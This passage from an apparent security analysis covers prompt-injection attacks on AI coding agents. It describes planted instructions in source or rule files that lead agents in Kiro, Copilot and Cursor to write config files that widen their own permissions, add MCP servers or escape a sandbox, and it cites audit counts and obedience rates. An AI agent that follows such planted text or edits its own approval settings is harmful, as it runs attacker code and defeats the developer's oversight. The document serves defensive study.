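| Fix | 0.1.42, August 2025 | 0.11, March 2026 | Confirmed in 0.11.130 |
| Public notice from AWS | 7 October 2025 | 2 June 2026 | None known |
| CVE | None | CVE-2026-10591 | None |

Rehberger tested Kiro on the day AWS released it. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes an attack that used an instruction planted in a source file comment. To trigger it, the developer only had to ask the agent about the code. The agent could then add a server to the project's MCP configuration, and the attacker's program started as soon as the agent saved the file. The agent could also edit the project's settings file, which listed the commands Kiro could run without approval. This edit is a permission-widening write, which runs nothing itself but changes settings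 so that later actions need no approval.

AWS released version 0.1.42 on 1 August 2025, and Rehberger lists the problems as fixed by 5 August. Two months later, in AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the company gave a narrower account of the fix. Before 0.1.42, Kiro hadn't asked for confirmation of these writes in either Autopilot or Supervised mode. From 0.1.42, it asked in Supervised mode. AWS doesn't claim any change to Autopilot, so developers who used that mode may have gained little from the update. (Kiro's modes have changed since. Version 1.4.154 replaces the Autopilot switch, where the feature is available, with a menu of three permission modes, according to Kiro's release notes.)

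AWS also wrote that an attacker would need "local system access" to plant the instructions. Rehberger describes a remote attacker who only has to control something the agent reads, such as the reply from an outside tool. That description fits the mechanism better, and AWS itself later said remote attackers could exploit CVE-2026-10591, which starts the same way. In a smaller error, the 2025 bulletin lists 0.1.42, the fixed version, as the affected one, probably because somebody left out a "less than" sign.

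The 2026 report from Intezer and Kodem concerns an MCP configuration file that sits in the user's home folder and applies to every project. Kiro's agent could write to this file without approval, and Kiro then reloaded it and started any server it listed. Kiro sometimes displayed a pop-up asking the user to approve the changed configuration, but Fishbein found that Kiro reloaded the file whatever the user answered. Unlike the attack through the tasks file, this one didn't require the developer to reopen the project. In the demonstration, the researchers' server received the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system within seconds.

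The researchers reproduced the flaw in Kiro 0.9.2 on macOS and 0.10.16 on Ubuntu. They reported it through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for vendors, and corresponded with its staff until the end of February. AWS's own disclosure team received the report on 6 March. On 3 April, AWS told the researchers that the latest release contained the fix, without naming the version. They then tested 0.11.130, and the attack no longer worked. By the time they published on 20 July, Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE.

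CVE-2026-10591 shouldn't be attached to this finding, although both involve the same Kiro tool and researchers reported them in the same month. The CVE's public record credits only Cymulate and describes commands that run when the user opens a folder, not when Kiro reloads a file. The record names the tasks file only as an example of an execution-sensitive path, so AWS may have considered the MCP file part of the same fix, but AWS hasn't published anything saying so.

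Someone who relies only on the CVE record could wrongly conclude that an installation is safe from the MCP attack. Build 0.11.28 is outside the affected range for CVE-2026-10591, but according to Gridinsoft's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*, 0.11.130 is the first build that the researchers explicitly confirmed as patched against that attack. The fix could have arrived in any build between 0.10.16 and 0.11.130.

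### A regression or a gap in the first fix?

Based on the published evidence, it is more likely that AWS's 2025 fix never covered the home folder than that the flaw it fixed has returned in the Intezer and Kodem finding. The two attacks look similar because both add a server to an MCP configuration file, and the two files have the same name.

Rehberger reported the configuration file inside the project, and Fishbein reported the one in the home folder, which a rule protecting the project file wouldn't necessarily cover. Fishbein writes that the home-folder file was unprotected "unlike other file paths" in Kiro, which suggests that AWS had left it off a list of protected paths. AWS described the 2025 fix as applying in Supervised mode, while Fishbein used Kiro's default settings and names Autopilot as the default for trusted workspaces. Both the file and the mode were therefore outside what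 AWS said it had fixed.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-89332, supports this reading. According to stack.watch's *Kiro Ide Aws Kiro Ide*, it let a malicious repository get the agent to change the workspace settings file in versions before 0.8.135. This is apparently the same file Rehberger used in 2025. The change redirected Powers, Kiro's feature for add-on packages, to the attacker's server, and Kiro sent project data there when the developer opened the Powers panel. Kiro introduced Powers in December 2025, four months after the first fix in version 0.1.42, so the agent could still write to the settings file in at least some circumstances after that fix.

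A test of the home-folder attack on version 0.1.42 would settle the question, but nobody has published one. AWS may have protected the file in Supervised mode, and a later release may have removed the protection.

Rehberger had advised AWS to make Kiro ask the user before its agent writes files, and to move sensitive options out of the project and into the user's profile. Moving the options stops a downloaded project from bringing its own settings, but it protects them from the agent only if the agent can't write to the profile. The 2026 finding showed that Kiro's agent could write at least one sensitive file in the home folder, so options moved there would have needed a separate rule to protect them.

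### Later Kiro bulletins

AWS has continued to publish flaws in Kiro since version 0.11. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reported the data leak through Powers in August 2026, and the CVE followed on 11 September. The fix, in version 0.8.135, was probably at least seven months old when the CVE was published, because Kiro had reached version 0.9 in early February. AWS advised anyone who had opened a project in a version before the fix to replace that project's credentials. The leak didn't run any code, but it depended on the same unapproved write as the flaws that did.

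A flaw from August is closer to CVE-2026-4295. On Windows, Kiro could run a planted program from a project folder instead of the installed program it was looking for. AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) lists Kiro IDE versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.212 as affected and 1.0.228 as fixed, and reports the same problem in the command-line version before 2.10.0. The attacker includes the program in the project, so the attack works without the agent writing any files.

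CVE-2026-95985, published on 24 September 2026, more closely matches the Intezer and Kodem finding. According to vuln.today, a malicious repository could make the agent's file-write tool put the attacker's content in Kiro's configuration folder in the user's home directory. Kiro loads material from this folder automatically. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.242, so it was still present months after AWS had protected the MCP configuration in the same folder. The description doesn't include the names of the files involved. AWS may have protected only the MCP file in 0.11 and left other files in the folder unprotected, or a later change may have weakened the protection.

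This attack also worked when the developer had opened the repository as an untrusted workspace, because Kiro's agent, unlike VS Code's agents, still ran there and could write files outside the project. Any message from the developer to the agent was enough to trigger the attack.

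## What happens when an agent can change its own permissions?

In 2025, Kiro's agent could edit the list of commands that Kiro ran without approval. Each command it added no longer triggered an approval prompt. A broader change to an agent's permissions can remove every prompt at once.

### How one write unlocks the rest

Approval prompts for commands offer little protection if the rules for when to prompt the user are in an ordinary workspace file. The agent can edit those rules without approval and then call its shell tool as usual, and the harness runs the command because its settings now permit it.

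In Cymulate's attack on Kiro, the attacker had to choose a command in advance and wait for the developer to reopen the folder. A write that widens the agent's permissions can give an attacker more control, because the agent can then run a command, read the result and choose the next one in the same session. It can also use all the other tools that used to require approval.

The point can be put more exactly. Suppose a policy P lets the agent take the set of actions A(P) without approval. If one of those actions replaces P with a looser policy P′, the agent can also take every action in A(P′), which may include loosening the policy again. Its real permissions are everything it can reach this way:

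A(P) ∪ A(P′) ∪ A(P″) ∪ …

The policy therefore limits the agent as intended only if none of the actions it allows can lead to a more permissive policy. If one setting turns off all approvals and the agent can write that setting, it can turn them off and then take any action that used to require approval.

### The Copilot case, CVE-2025-53773

GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, had such a setting in VS Code. Johann Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, about two weeks before he reported the similar one in Kiro. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the model in the demonstration followed text planted in a source file and edited the workspace settings file, creating it if the project had none. One added line switched off all of Copilot's confirmations. The agent could then run terminal commands, which Rehberger showed an attacker could use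 to install malware and control the machine remotely. The setting was experimental, but ordinary releases of VS Code included it, and it worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

The developer could see the edit but could not stop it before it took effect. Copilot displayed each change with buttons to keep or undo it, but it had already saved the file, so the "keep" button did nothing, as GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains. GitHub says the automatic saving is intentional because the agent changes several files step by step. VS Code also reloaded its settings after each change, so the new permissions applied while the buttons were still on the screen.

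A GitHub researcher had found a related attack that used the settings file in the user's profile. The agent changed how an MCP server started, and the researcher's test program opened before anyone could review the edit. The test is dated 28 May 2025, a month before Rehberger's report, which probably explains why Microsoft told Rehberger it was already tracking the issue.

Microsoft published the flaw on 12 August 2025 with a CVSS score of 7.8. Its advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk, who each found the flaw independently. The Kiro tasks flaw scored a point higher only because AWS rated its attack vector as network, while Microsoft rated this one as local, so the gap doesn't mean the Copilot flaw was less serious.

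Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, but the advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft development program, as affected, in 17.14 versions before 17.14.12. The public record, GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), also omits VS Code, so a scanner that relied on the record would not have flagged an old copy of VS Code. The record also classifies the flaw as command injection (CWE-77), although the command ran through Copilot's normal terminal tool and the fault was that the agent could change its own permissions.

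### What the first fix missed

Rehberger considered the flaw fixed with Microsoft's August updates, but VS Code's protections arrived in stages. By 25 August, VS Code had stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace. GitHub wrote that only Insiders, the test version of the editor, then required confirmation for edits to sensitive files inside the workspace. The regular version began requiring confirmation on 11 September. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now had to ask before editing common system folders, files outside the workspace, or dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot).

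Microsoft also changed the setting that turned off all confirmations, after noticing that people switched it on without thinking through the consequences. Some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. Microsoft renamed the setting without carrying over anyone's old choice, and added a warning that appears the first time the setting would take effect.

Marzuk found a way around the fix. In a post of 27 November 2025, which Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces, Marzuk described CVE-2025-64660 as Microsoft's fix for a bypass of CVE-2025-53773. The bypass used a different file, a .code-workspace file, where VS Code can save a set of open folders and their settings. An agent that could edit this file could again get code to run, according to The Hacker News (2025). The file's name doesn't begin with a dot, which may be why the September rule missed it.

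Microsoft fixed this flaw in VS Code 1.106.2 and published it on 20 November, crediting Marzuk, Tarek Nakkouch and AmeenBasha M K. Five days later, according to the revision notes in Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), it corrected the impact to remote code execution and changed the score to 8.0. The old score was apparently 5.7, which Intruder still displays next to the original description of the flaw as a security feature bypass. The old score counted only the harm of the unauthorized change itself, but a write that widens permissions should also be scored on what the attacker can do afterwards, as the new score does.

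The first fix had another gap besides the .code-workspace file. Visual Studio Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), published on 11 November, reports that the check covered changes to existing files but not the creation of new ones. Rehberger's published attack had included creating the settings file, so Microsoft could have tested for this. The renamed setting and its warning would still have interrupted that exact attack, but an attacker could instead use other settings in the same file that name programs for the editor to run. Two more advisories from the same month, Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62449* and *CVE-2025-62453*, cover other ways around the sensitive-file protection.

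### The same gaps in Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor similarly fixed a flaw involving the settings file and then had to fix a bypass through the .code-workspace file, according to *CVE-2025-61590*, an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE adds that the editor automatically creates such a file for an unsaved session, so a project doesn't need to contain one. Cursor's check on protected files also sometimes failed to recognise them. GCVE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) describes a check that distinguished between capital and small letters in file names on systems that don't. After Cursor fixed that, NVD's *CVE-2025-64107 Detail* reported that the check missed some ways of writing a path on Windows.

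*Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), Anthropic's advisory on GitHub, describes a sandbox flaw involving two settings files in the same project folder. The sandbox always made one file read-only, but it protected the other only if that file existed when Claude Code started. If it didn't, code inside the sandbox could create it and add a hook. On the next restart, Claude Code ran the hook outside the sandbox with the user's privileges. VS Code's check had a similar gap, since both products protected a file's contents but not the place where the file would go.

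| Flaw | Product | What the agent could write | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62453 | VS Code | Sensitive files, because of weak checks on the model's output | Before 1.105.0 | 1.105.0 |
| CVE-2025-62222 | Copilot Chat | Sensitive files that did not yet exist | 0.32.4 and earlier | 0.32.5 |
| CVE-2025-62449 | Copilot Chat | Sensitive files, because of a fault in handling paths | Before 0.32.5 | 0.32.5 |
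| CVE-2025-64660 | VS Code | The .code-workspace file | Before 1.106.2 | 1.106.2 |
| CVE-2025-59944 | Cursor | Sensitive files, on systems that ignore capitals | 1.6.23 and earlier | 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-61590 | Cursor | The .code-workspace file | Before 1.7 | 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-64107 | Cursor on Windows | Sensitive files, because of a fault in handling paths | 1.7.52 and earlier | 2.0 |
| CVE-2026-25725 | Claude Code | A settings file missing at start-up | Before 2.1.2 | 2.1.2 |

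Copilot's approvals could still be bypassed a year after the first fix. In August 2026, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* reported that planted instructions could make the agent run commands without confirmation in VS Code versions before 1.132.1. The advisory doesn't explain how, so it's unclear whether the agent again widened its own permissions by writing to a file.

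### Keeping the policy out of reach

Most of these patches improve the check that guards the policy but leave the policy where the agent can reach it. The check then has to recognise every policy file, under every name the system accepts for it. A sounder principle is that a restricted program must not be able to write the policy that restricts it. Operating systems already apply this principle to people. On Linux, for example, an ordinary account can't edit the file that lists who may act as administrator.

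The principle is harder to apply to a coding agent, because the harness runs under the developer's account and the developer sometimes has a good reason to change the settings. The policy also spans more than one file, including saved approvals, the sandbox's configuration and the list of protected paths. In VS Code, that list is a setting, so the check must also cover changes to that setting.

Rehberger recommended moving the policy to the user's profile for Kiro, but this fails if the agent can also write to the profile, as Copilot's agent did in the GitHub researcher's test of May 2025. VS Code has barred edits outside the workspace since the summer of 2025, but Microsoft's *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes a flaw from 2026 that let the agent make such edits when the user had turned on automatic approval of edits. Moving the policy is still worth doing, but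 mainly to protect against hostile projects.

**Settings that an administrator manages** come closest to the principle, because a value the agent writes has no effect even if the write succeeds. According to Visual Studio Code's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*, a policy value overrides the same setting at every other level, including the user's and the workspace's. An organisation can use a policy to keep the approve-everything setting off.

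Visual Studio Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes similar controls for Copilot. When several managed sources set permission rules, VS Code combines them in the most restrictive way. Administrators can also list the MCP servers that developers may run, and neither user settings nor a workspace file can extend that list. A rule that matches only a server's name offers little protection because whoever writes the configuration file chooses the name, so an agent could keep an approved name and substitute another program. A rule that matches the exact command would block that substitution.

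The drawback is that someone has to act as administrator. Since June 2026, Copilot has accepted managed settings from a file on machines without device management (GitHub, 2026). This makes the remedy practical for small teams, as long as the developer's own account can't write to the file. A developer who works alone and runs everything from an administrator account gains much less.

A sandbox can make policy files read-only, so that the operating system refuses any write to them. This also covers commands that the agent runs inside the sandbox, which a check in the file-write tool doesn't. Microsoft warns that VS Code's approval step for sensitive edits doesn't guarantee protection against changes by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it. The Claude Code flaw shows that read-only protection has to cover files that don't exist yet. The harness could create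 empty placeholders for them or make the whole settings folder read-only.

A harness can let its configuration files change but apply the changes only after the user agrees. VS Code's new warning works this way, as does the review that Codex requires for new or altered hooks. The check applies no matter who changed the file or how, so the harness doesn't need a complete list of the ways to write to it. But the harness must wait for the user's answer, which Kiro failed to do when it reloaded its MCP configuration whatever the user chose. The consent also has to cover the particular change. VS Code's release notes mention a warning only on first use, so a developer who once accepted it might see nothing when an agent later turns the setting on.

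Microsoft seems to have moved away from this remedy for MCP servers. In August 2025, GitHub listed a dialog that the user had to accept before VS Code started a server. VS Code's current guidance warns that once the user has trusted a project, servers in its configuration can start without a separate prompt. Protection then depends mainly on the check on the agent's edits to that configuration.

For a company, managed settings are the best of the four because they still apply after a successful write. For an individual, read-only files combined with consent before reloading give the most protection, because an attacker would have to get past both the sandbox and the user.

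### When one agent rewrites another's settings

Many developers use more than one coding agent on the same project, and the agents often keep their configuration files in the project folder. In the Copilot report, Rehberger warned that one agent could overwrite another's files, for example to add approved commands or MCP servers. Rehberger didn't demonstrate this attack there, but it requires only the same flaw that lets an agent change its own permissions.

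Suppose agent A protects its own settings perfectly but treats agent B's as ordinary project files. Planted text gets A to add a command to B's approved list. The next time the developer uses B, it runs that command without asking. Neither agent has broken its own rules, so a test of either product alone would find nothing wrong. If B doesn't protect A's settings, it could then loosen them in the same way.

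A list of protected paths prevents one agent from changing another's settings only if each vendor includes every other vendor's files and updates the list as new products appear. A general rule, such as VS Code's confirmation for edits to dotfiles, works better. It should catch many of these changes because Claude Code and Cursor both keep project settings in folders whose names begin with a dot. Requiring an agent to get the user's consent before it reloads changed settings works better still, because the agent can ask about a change without knowing that another agent made it.

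Managed settings protect only the products that enforce them. VS Code can also run the Claude and Codex harnesses, but neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default wherever those settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can make an exception, and sessions in the permitted harness then run without Copilot's managed controls. In a workspace with such an exception, the managed values still override any edit Claude Code makes to Copilot's settings. But if Copilot edits Claude Code's settings, the only safeguards are Copilot's confirmation step and any checks Claude Code makes when it loads the file.

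## How many coding tools have had the flaw?

The cases so far come mostly from Kiro, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, perhaps only because researchers looked there first. A few teams have tested many products at once. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presented the largest of these audits in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia 2026. They had sent vendors 81 reports when they stopped counting.

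### The Black Hat Asia count

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman sorted their reports into three categories. The file-system reports are the closest to the flaw described here. Most describe an agent that can write outside its project or to a sensitive file inside it, such as one that lists MCP servers or permitted commands. In the command-injection reports, the harness allows a command it should have blocked. The sandbox reports describe escapes from the sandbox, some of which also end with a write to a protected settings file.

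| Category | Reports | CVEs | Share with a CVE | CVEs already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 4 |
| Command injection | 26 | 7 | 26.9% | 2 |
| Sandbox | 13 | 1 | 7.7% | 1 |

The file-system total seems to be off by one. The rows for the individual products add up to 42, which is also the number needed for the three categories to total 81. Using 42 raises the CVE share slightly, to 21.4%. The CVEs in the tables add up to 17, although the researchers give a total of 18.

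Ten of those 17 CVEs were only reserved at the time of the talk, so they had numbers but no public entries. Without them, the categories hardly differ. Of the file-system reports, 9.5% had a public CVE (taking 42 as the total), compared with 7.7% in each of the other two categories. With only 13 sandbox reports, one more public CVE would double the share for that category. The table is therefore poor evidence that vendors take one category more seriously than another.

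*Bad Vibes* (2026), the abstract of a Black Hat talk, mentions more than 70 serious vulnerabilities. This figure counts reports to vendors, so a mistake that six products share counts six times. The talk's subtitle, "Pwning Coding Agents 70 Times With The Same Bugs", also indicates this repetition. The abstract includes Amazon Q among the affected products, though the later tables have no row for it.

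Ashkenazi and Tsukerman don't explain how they chose the products or name any that they tested and found clean. Fifteen products have at least one file-system report, but the number tested is unknown.

The researchers also don't say how many reports vendors confirmed. They mention "many more fixes and acknowledgements" beyond the CVEs, and about $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. A bounty is decent evidence that the vendor accepted a finding. The tables list no CVE for OpenAI's Codex or for Google's two products, so both companies apparently paid for findings that had no CVE when the researchers spoke.

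### What other teams found

Ari Marzouk (spelled Marzuk in Microsoft's advisories) found the .code-workspace bypass in Copilot as part of a larger project, IDEsaster. Over about six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions, of which 24 had CVEs by December 2025, according to The Hacker News. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said that several of the attacks worked on every AI editor tested, but The Hacker News doesn't give the number of editors.

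Marzouk attributes the flaws to vendors leaving the underlying editor out of their threat model. They treat its features as safe because the features have been there for years, then add an agent that can use them. If that's right, the 24 CVEs represent far fewer than 24 separate mistakes, because products built on the same editor inherit the same features.

Only part of IDEsaster concerns files that later run. The Hacker News lists ten CVEs in three groups of attacks. In two groups, the agent edits a settings or workspace file and the editor then runs the attacker's program. These two groups account for seven of the ten CVEs, in Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed. Both depend on the agent writing files without approval, which was the default inside the workspace. The third group leaks data without running code.

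*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller, academic test that addresses the question more directly. The researchers tested whether text from the web could make an agent put a harmful command into a configuration file that a program would later use. They tried nine pairings of an agent with an editor, which they describe as mainstream: Copilot in two editors, Cline, Augment, Cursor, Trae, Windsurf, Lingma and Zed. They could plant the command in all nine, and it ran in all except Cursor. Two major vendors had acknowledged reports of the flaw when the researchers submitted the paper.

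*Cuckoo Attack* tests a somewhat broader attack than an unapproved write. The attack hides a harmful command in a configuration change that the user has asked for, so a user who sees an approval prompt is likely to accept it. A product that asks before every write could therefore still fail the test.

The third audit comes from the security company Mindgard, whose researcher Piotr Ryciak presented it at the [un]prompted conference in March 2026. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) names Codex, Kiro, Antigravity and Cursor among the products and reports that vendors had fixed some of the flaws and were still fixing others, but it gives no total. The figure of 37 vulnerabilities in more than 15 tools comes from Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*. Enyioha works on OpenCode, one of the affected tools, and so had little reason to exaggerate. All 37 led to code execution, leaked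 data or a sandbox escape, and Mindgard grouped them into 25 patterns.

Many of Mindgard's findings don't require the agent to write anything. Enyioha's examples include configuration that arrives with a project and runs before the tool asks whether the user trusts the folder, much as in the GitSpawn flaws, and configuration that a collaborator changes after the user has trusted the folder. This audit therefore adds at most 37 findings to the count of unapproved writes, and possibly far fewer.

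Several narrower tests also found flaws in multiple tools. According to *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), Embrace The Red's "Month of AI Bugs" documented more than two dozen flaws in several vendors' agents in August 2025. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security got agents in four tools to write files that a program outside the sandbox later ran. Mascellino's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that Wiz found the same approval flaw in six assistants.

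Combining three of these lists gives a rough minimum of 18 tools. The file-system table from Black Hat Asia has 15 products, the test by Liu and colleagues adds Augment, Lingma and Zed, and the two relevant groups in IDEsaster add none. The count is rough because the file-system category may include a few reports unrelated to execution-sensitive files. Still, the 18 include most of the best-known coding agents, and none of these teams names a product that withstood its tests.

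### Why few CVEs can mean little testing

It would be natural to rank products by their CVEs, but the number of CVEs depends on three things:

CVEs = flaws × share of flaws found × share of found flaws that get a CVE

Suppose two products have 20 flaws each. Researchers find 10 in the first product, and its vendor assigns CVEs to five of them. They find two in the second, and its vendor fixes both without announcing them, so it has no CVEs. The second product looks safer, but its users are probably worse off because its vendor still doesn't know about 18 of the flaws.

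The share of flaws found depends heavily on who looks and how, so a low count can make a tool look safer than it is. *AgentLens* (2026) presents a system for auditing AI agents automatically and includes a test on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The test lists 20 known vulnerabilities in it. When the model Claude Opus 4.6 searched for them three times without the system's help, it found none in one run and two in each of the others.

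*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of the software that confines agents' code, gives three possible explanations for a product having no CVEs: it has no flaws, nobody has looked for them, or the vendor fixed them silently. The first is unlikely for any program of reasonable size. A high CVE count may reflect more security work.

Vendors largely decide how many of these flaws get a CVE. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, warns that a CVE count may be a better indicator of a vendor's policy than of a system's security. For example, Cursor once tied the user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so an attacker could change the command behind the name without triggering a new prompt. Cursor fixed this within 13 days, and the flaw became CVE-2025-54136, with a score of 7.2. In February 2026 Mindgard reported the same pattern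 in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Google closed its report as intended behaviour.

Four products had the same pattern, but only one received a CVE, and its vendor was the one that fixed the problem. Mindgard has an interest in having its reports accepted, but it notes that the vendors disputed whether the behaviour was a security flaw, not how their products behave.

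The Black Hat Asia results, rearranged by product, show how widely the CVE share varies:

| Product | File system | Command injection | Sandbox | All reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Copilot in VS Code | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
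| All others | 10 | 11 | 0 | 21 | 10 |

Claude Code and Codex each have six file-system reports and no CVEs, while Cursor has eight reports and three CVEs. Together, the seven named products have 7 CVEs for 60 reports (12%). The other products have 10 CVEs for 21 reports (48%), though all ten were still only reserved. This fits the researchers' remark that most of the big vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. They conclude that a lack of vulnerabilities is probably not the reason a coding agent has few CVEs.

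The table covers only what these two researchers reported, so a zero doesn't mean that a product has no CVEs. Kiro has a zero, although AWS has published several CVEs for it.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides up a flaw. In Claude Code, Mindgard found nine more routes through the same gap in the trust check, which could count as one flaw or as ten. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) calls this abstraction bias. It is one of four biases the paper takes from Christey and Martin, who maintained two vulnerability databases. The other three are selection (which products people study), publication (which results they release) and measurement (mistakes in judging whether a problem is real and how bad it is). All four affect the audits as well as the CVE records.

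Some CVEs for coding agents don't involve files that later run. *AgentLens* lists two CVEs for the coding agent Aider, one of which covers planted project guidance that leads the agent to write insecure database code. A count of CVEs by product name would include it alongside a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on the developer's machine.

Figures also change as people repeat them. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes more than 30 CVEs to IDEsaster, which had more than 30 flaws but only 24 CVEs. Mindgard's *Disclosures*, a running tally, listed 156 reported vulnerabilities in November 2026, of which vendors had accepted 132 and patched 98. These figures show how often vendors accept Mindgard's reports, but they cover AI software of every kind, including NVIDIA's tools for running models, so it would be a similar mistake to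 quote them as a count for coding agents.

### Overlap, exposure and current versions

The audits add up to well over 100 findings, but some are certainly duplicates. Marzouk and Rehberger, for example, both reported CVE-2025-53773 in Copilot. In Kiro, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman made five file-system reports, and three other teams reported files that the same agent could write. Nobody has published a comparison, so the five could be new, or they could mostly repeat what AWS already knew. To find out, someone would have to compare the causes of the flaws one by one, as *AgentLens* did to remove duplicates from its OpenClaw list. The vendors have the reports needed to do this.

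The audits also don't measure how often ordinary users are exposed. They show that an attack can work on a product, usually in a demonstration the researchers set up. A real attack succeeds only if the user's agent comes across the attacker's text and the model follows it, on a version and with settings that allow the write.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 124 users of AI code editors about how willing they were to hand configuration tasks to an agent, on a scale where the top score meant they had already done so. About 80% were highly willing to let an agent set up a development environment from a README file, 74% to let it create or change build files, and 73% to let it update editor settings. The respondents came from developer communities and academic forums, so they may not represent all users, and their willingness doesn't show how often they delegate these tasks. Still, the results suggest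 that agents often have a legitimate reason to read a stranger's instructions and then edit a sensitive file, so an attacker wouldn't have to wait for an unusual request.

An audit also goes out of date quickly. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman give no version numbers in their tables, and Liu and colleagues tested products as they stood in 2025. CVE entries should fill this gap, but *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* found that most systems don't accurately report which versions a CVE affects. The records for Kiro and Copilot had this problem.

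Mindgard cites VS Code as a model for other vendors because, according to its documentation, VS Code showed a new trust prompt whenever an MCP server's configuration changed. VS Code seems to have loosened that rule for trusted projects since, so a developer who relied on Mindgard's comparison could expect a prompt that no longer appears.

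## How often does an agent obey a planted instruction?

An outsider can exploit a writable file only if the model follows the outsider's text. Published success rates for attacks on coding agents range from zero to 84%. The rates vary partly because models have improved since 2025, and partly because tests differ in where researchers plant the text, how carefully they word it and what they count as a success.

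### Where the 84% comes from

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Cursor and Copilot by planting harmful instructions in rule files. These files contain instructions for how an agent should write code for a project, and developers often copy them from the internet. The researchers prepared 314 harmful instructions covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. In each test, a script opened one of five open-source projects in the editor, added the altered rule file and prompted the agent to rework the code according to the rules. The agent could run any command without approval. Each test ran once, for up to three minutes.

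A test counted as a success if the agent ran a command that partly matched the intended one, even if the attack was incomplete. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found the automatic verdict correct 99.1% of the time. The criterion is loose, but the agent carried out the whole harmful action in 89.6% of the successful attacks.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%, depending on the project. In tests of specific models on one project, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted text 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it about 75% of the time in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. Both editors used the same models, so Copilot's lower rates must be partly due to its harness.

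Two conditions favoured the attacker. Agents are supposed to obey rule files, so an instruction there probably has a better chance than one on a web page, and with automatic approval on, no developer could step in. However, the researchers made little effort to disguise their instructions. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, 15 to 19 succeeded however the developer's request was worded, but changing the wording around the planted instruction produced anywhere from 0 to 19 successes. The rates therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers wrote their attacks.

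### Startup files and other lasting changes

Persistence is the ATT&CK category closest to files that later run. It covers ways of keeping access to a computer after the first break-in. In Cursor, the attack succeeded in 62.7% of persistence tests (116 of 185), compared with 91.1% of tests where the agent only had to look around the system. The agents seem to have been somewhat less likely to follow instructions to make lasting changes, though they still did so in most tests.

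*Your AI, My Shell* reports results by technique for only one project. The table shows the total successes across the five combinations of editor and model.

| What the planted text asked the agent to change | Successes |
|---|---|
| Commands that run on an event, such as opening a shell | 35 of 45 |
| Scheduled tasks | 27 of 40 |
| System services | 10 of 15 |
| The SSH authorized_keys file | 4 of 5 |
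| Scripts that run when the system starts | 1 of 10 |

In ATT&CK, the category in the first row includes edits to shell startup files, but the paper gives no figure for those edits alone. In a separate demonstration, Copilot changed the user's shell startup file after reading a planted rule. In the SSH test, the agent was told only to rewrite the file with its existing contents, so a success shows that it would overwrite the file, but not that it would add a stranger's key. The second-to-last row is based on one instruction and the last row on two, so they are weak evidence of how often agents obey.

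In nearly all these tests the agent used its shell tool, which a harness can guard with approval prompts. In one variation that comes closer to the flaw in file-write tools, the researchers asked the agent to put the harmful commands into the project's source code, and the resulting file contained them in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). Developers routinely run their own source code, so an approval prompt for the agent's commands wouldn't have stopped the code from running later.

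### Harmful text inside a change the user wanted

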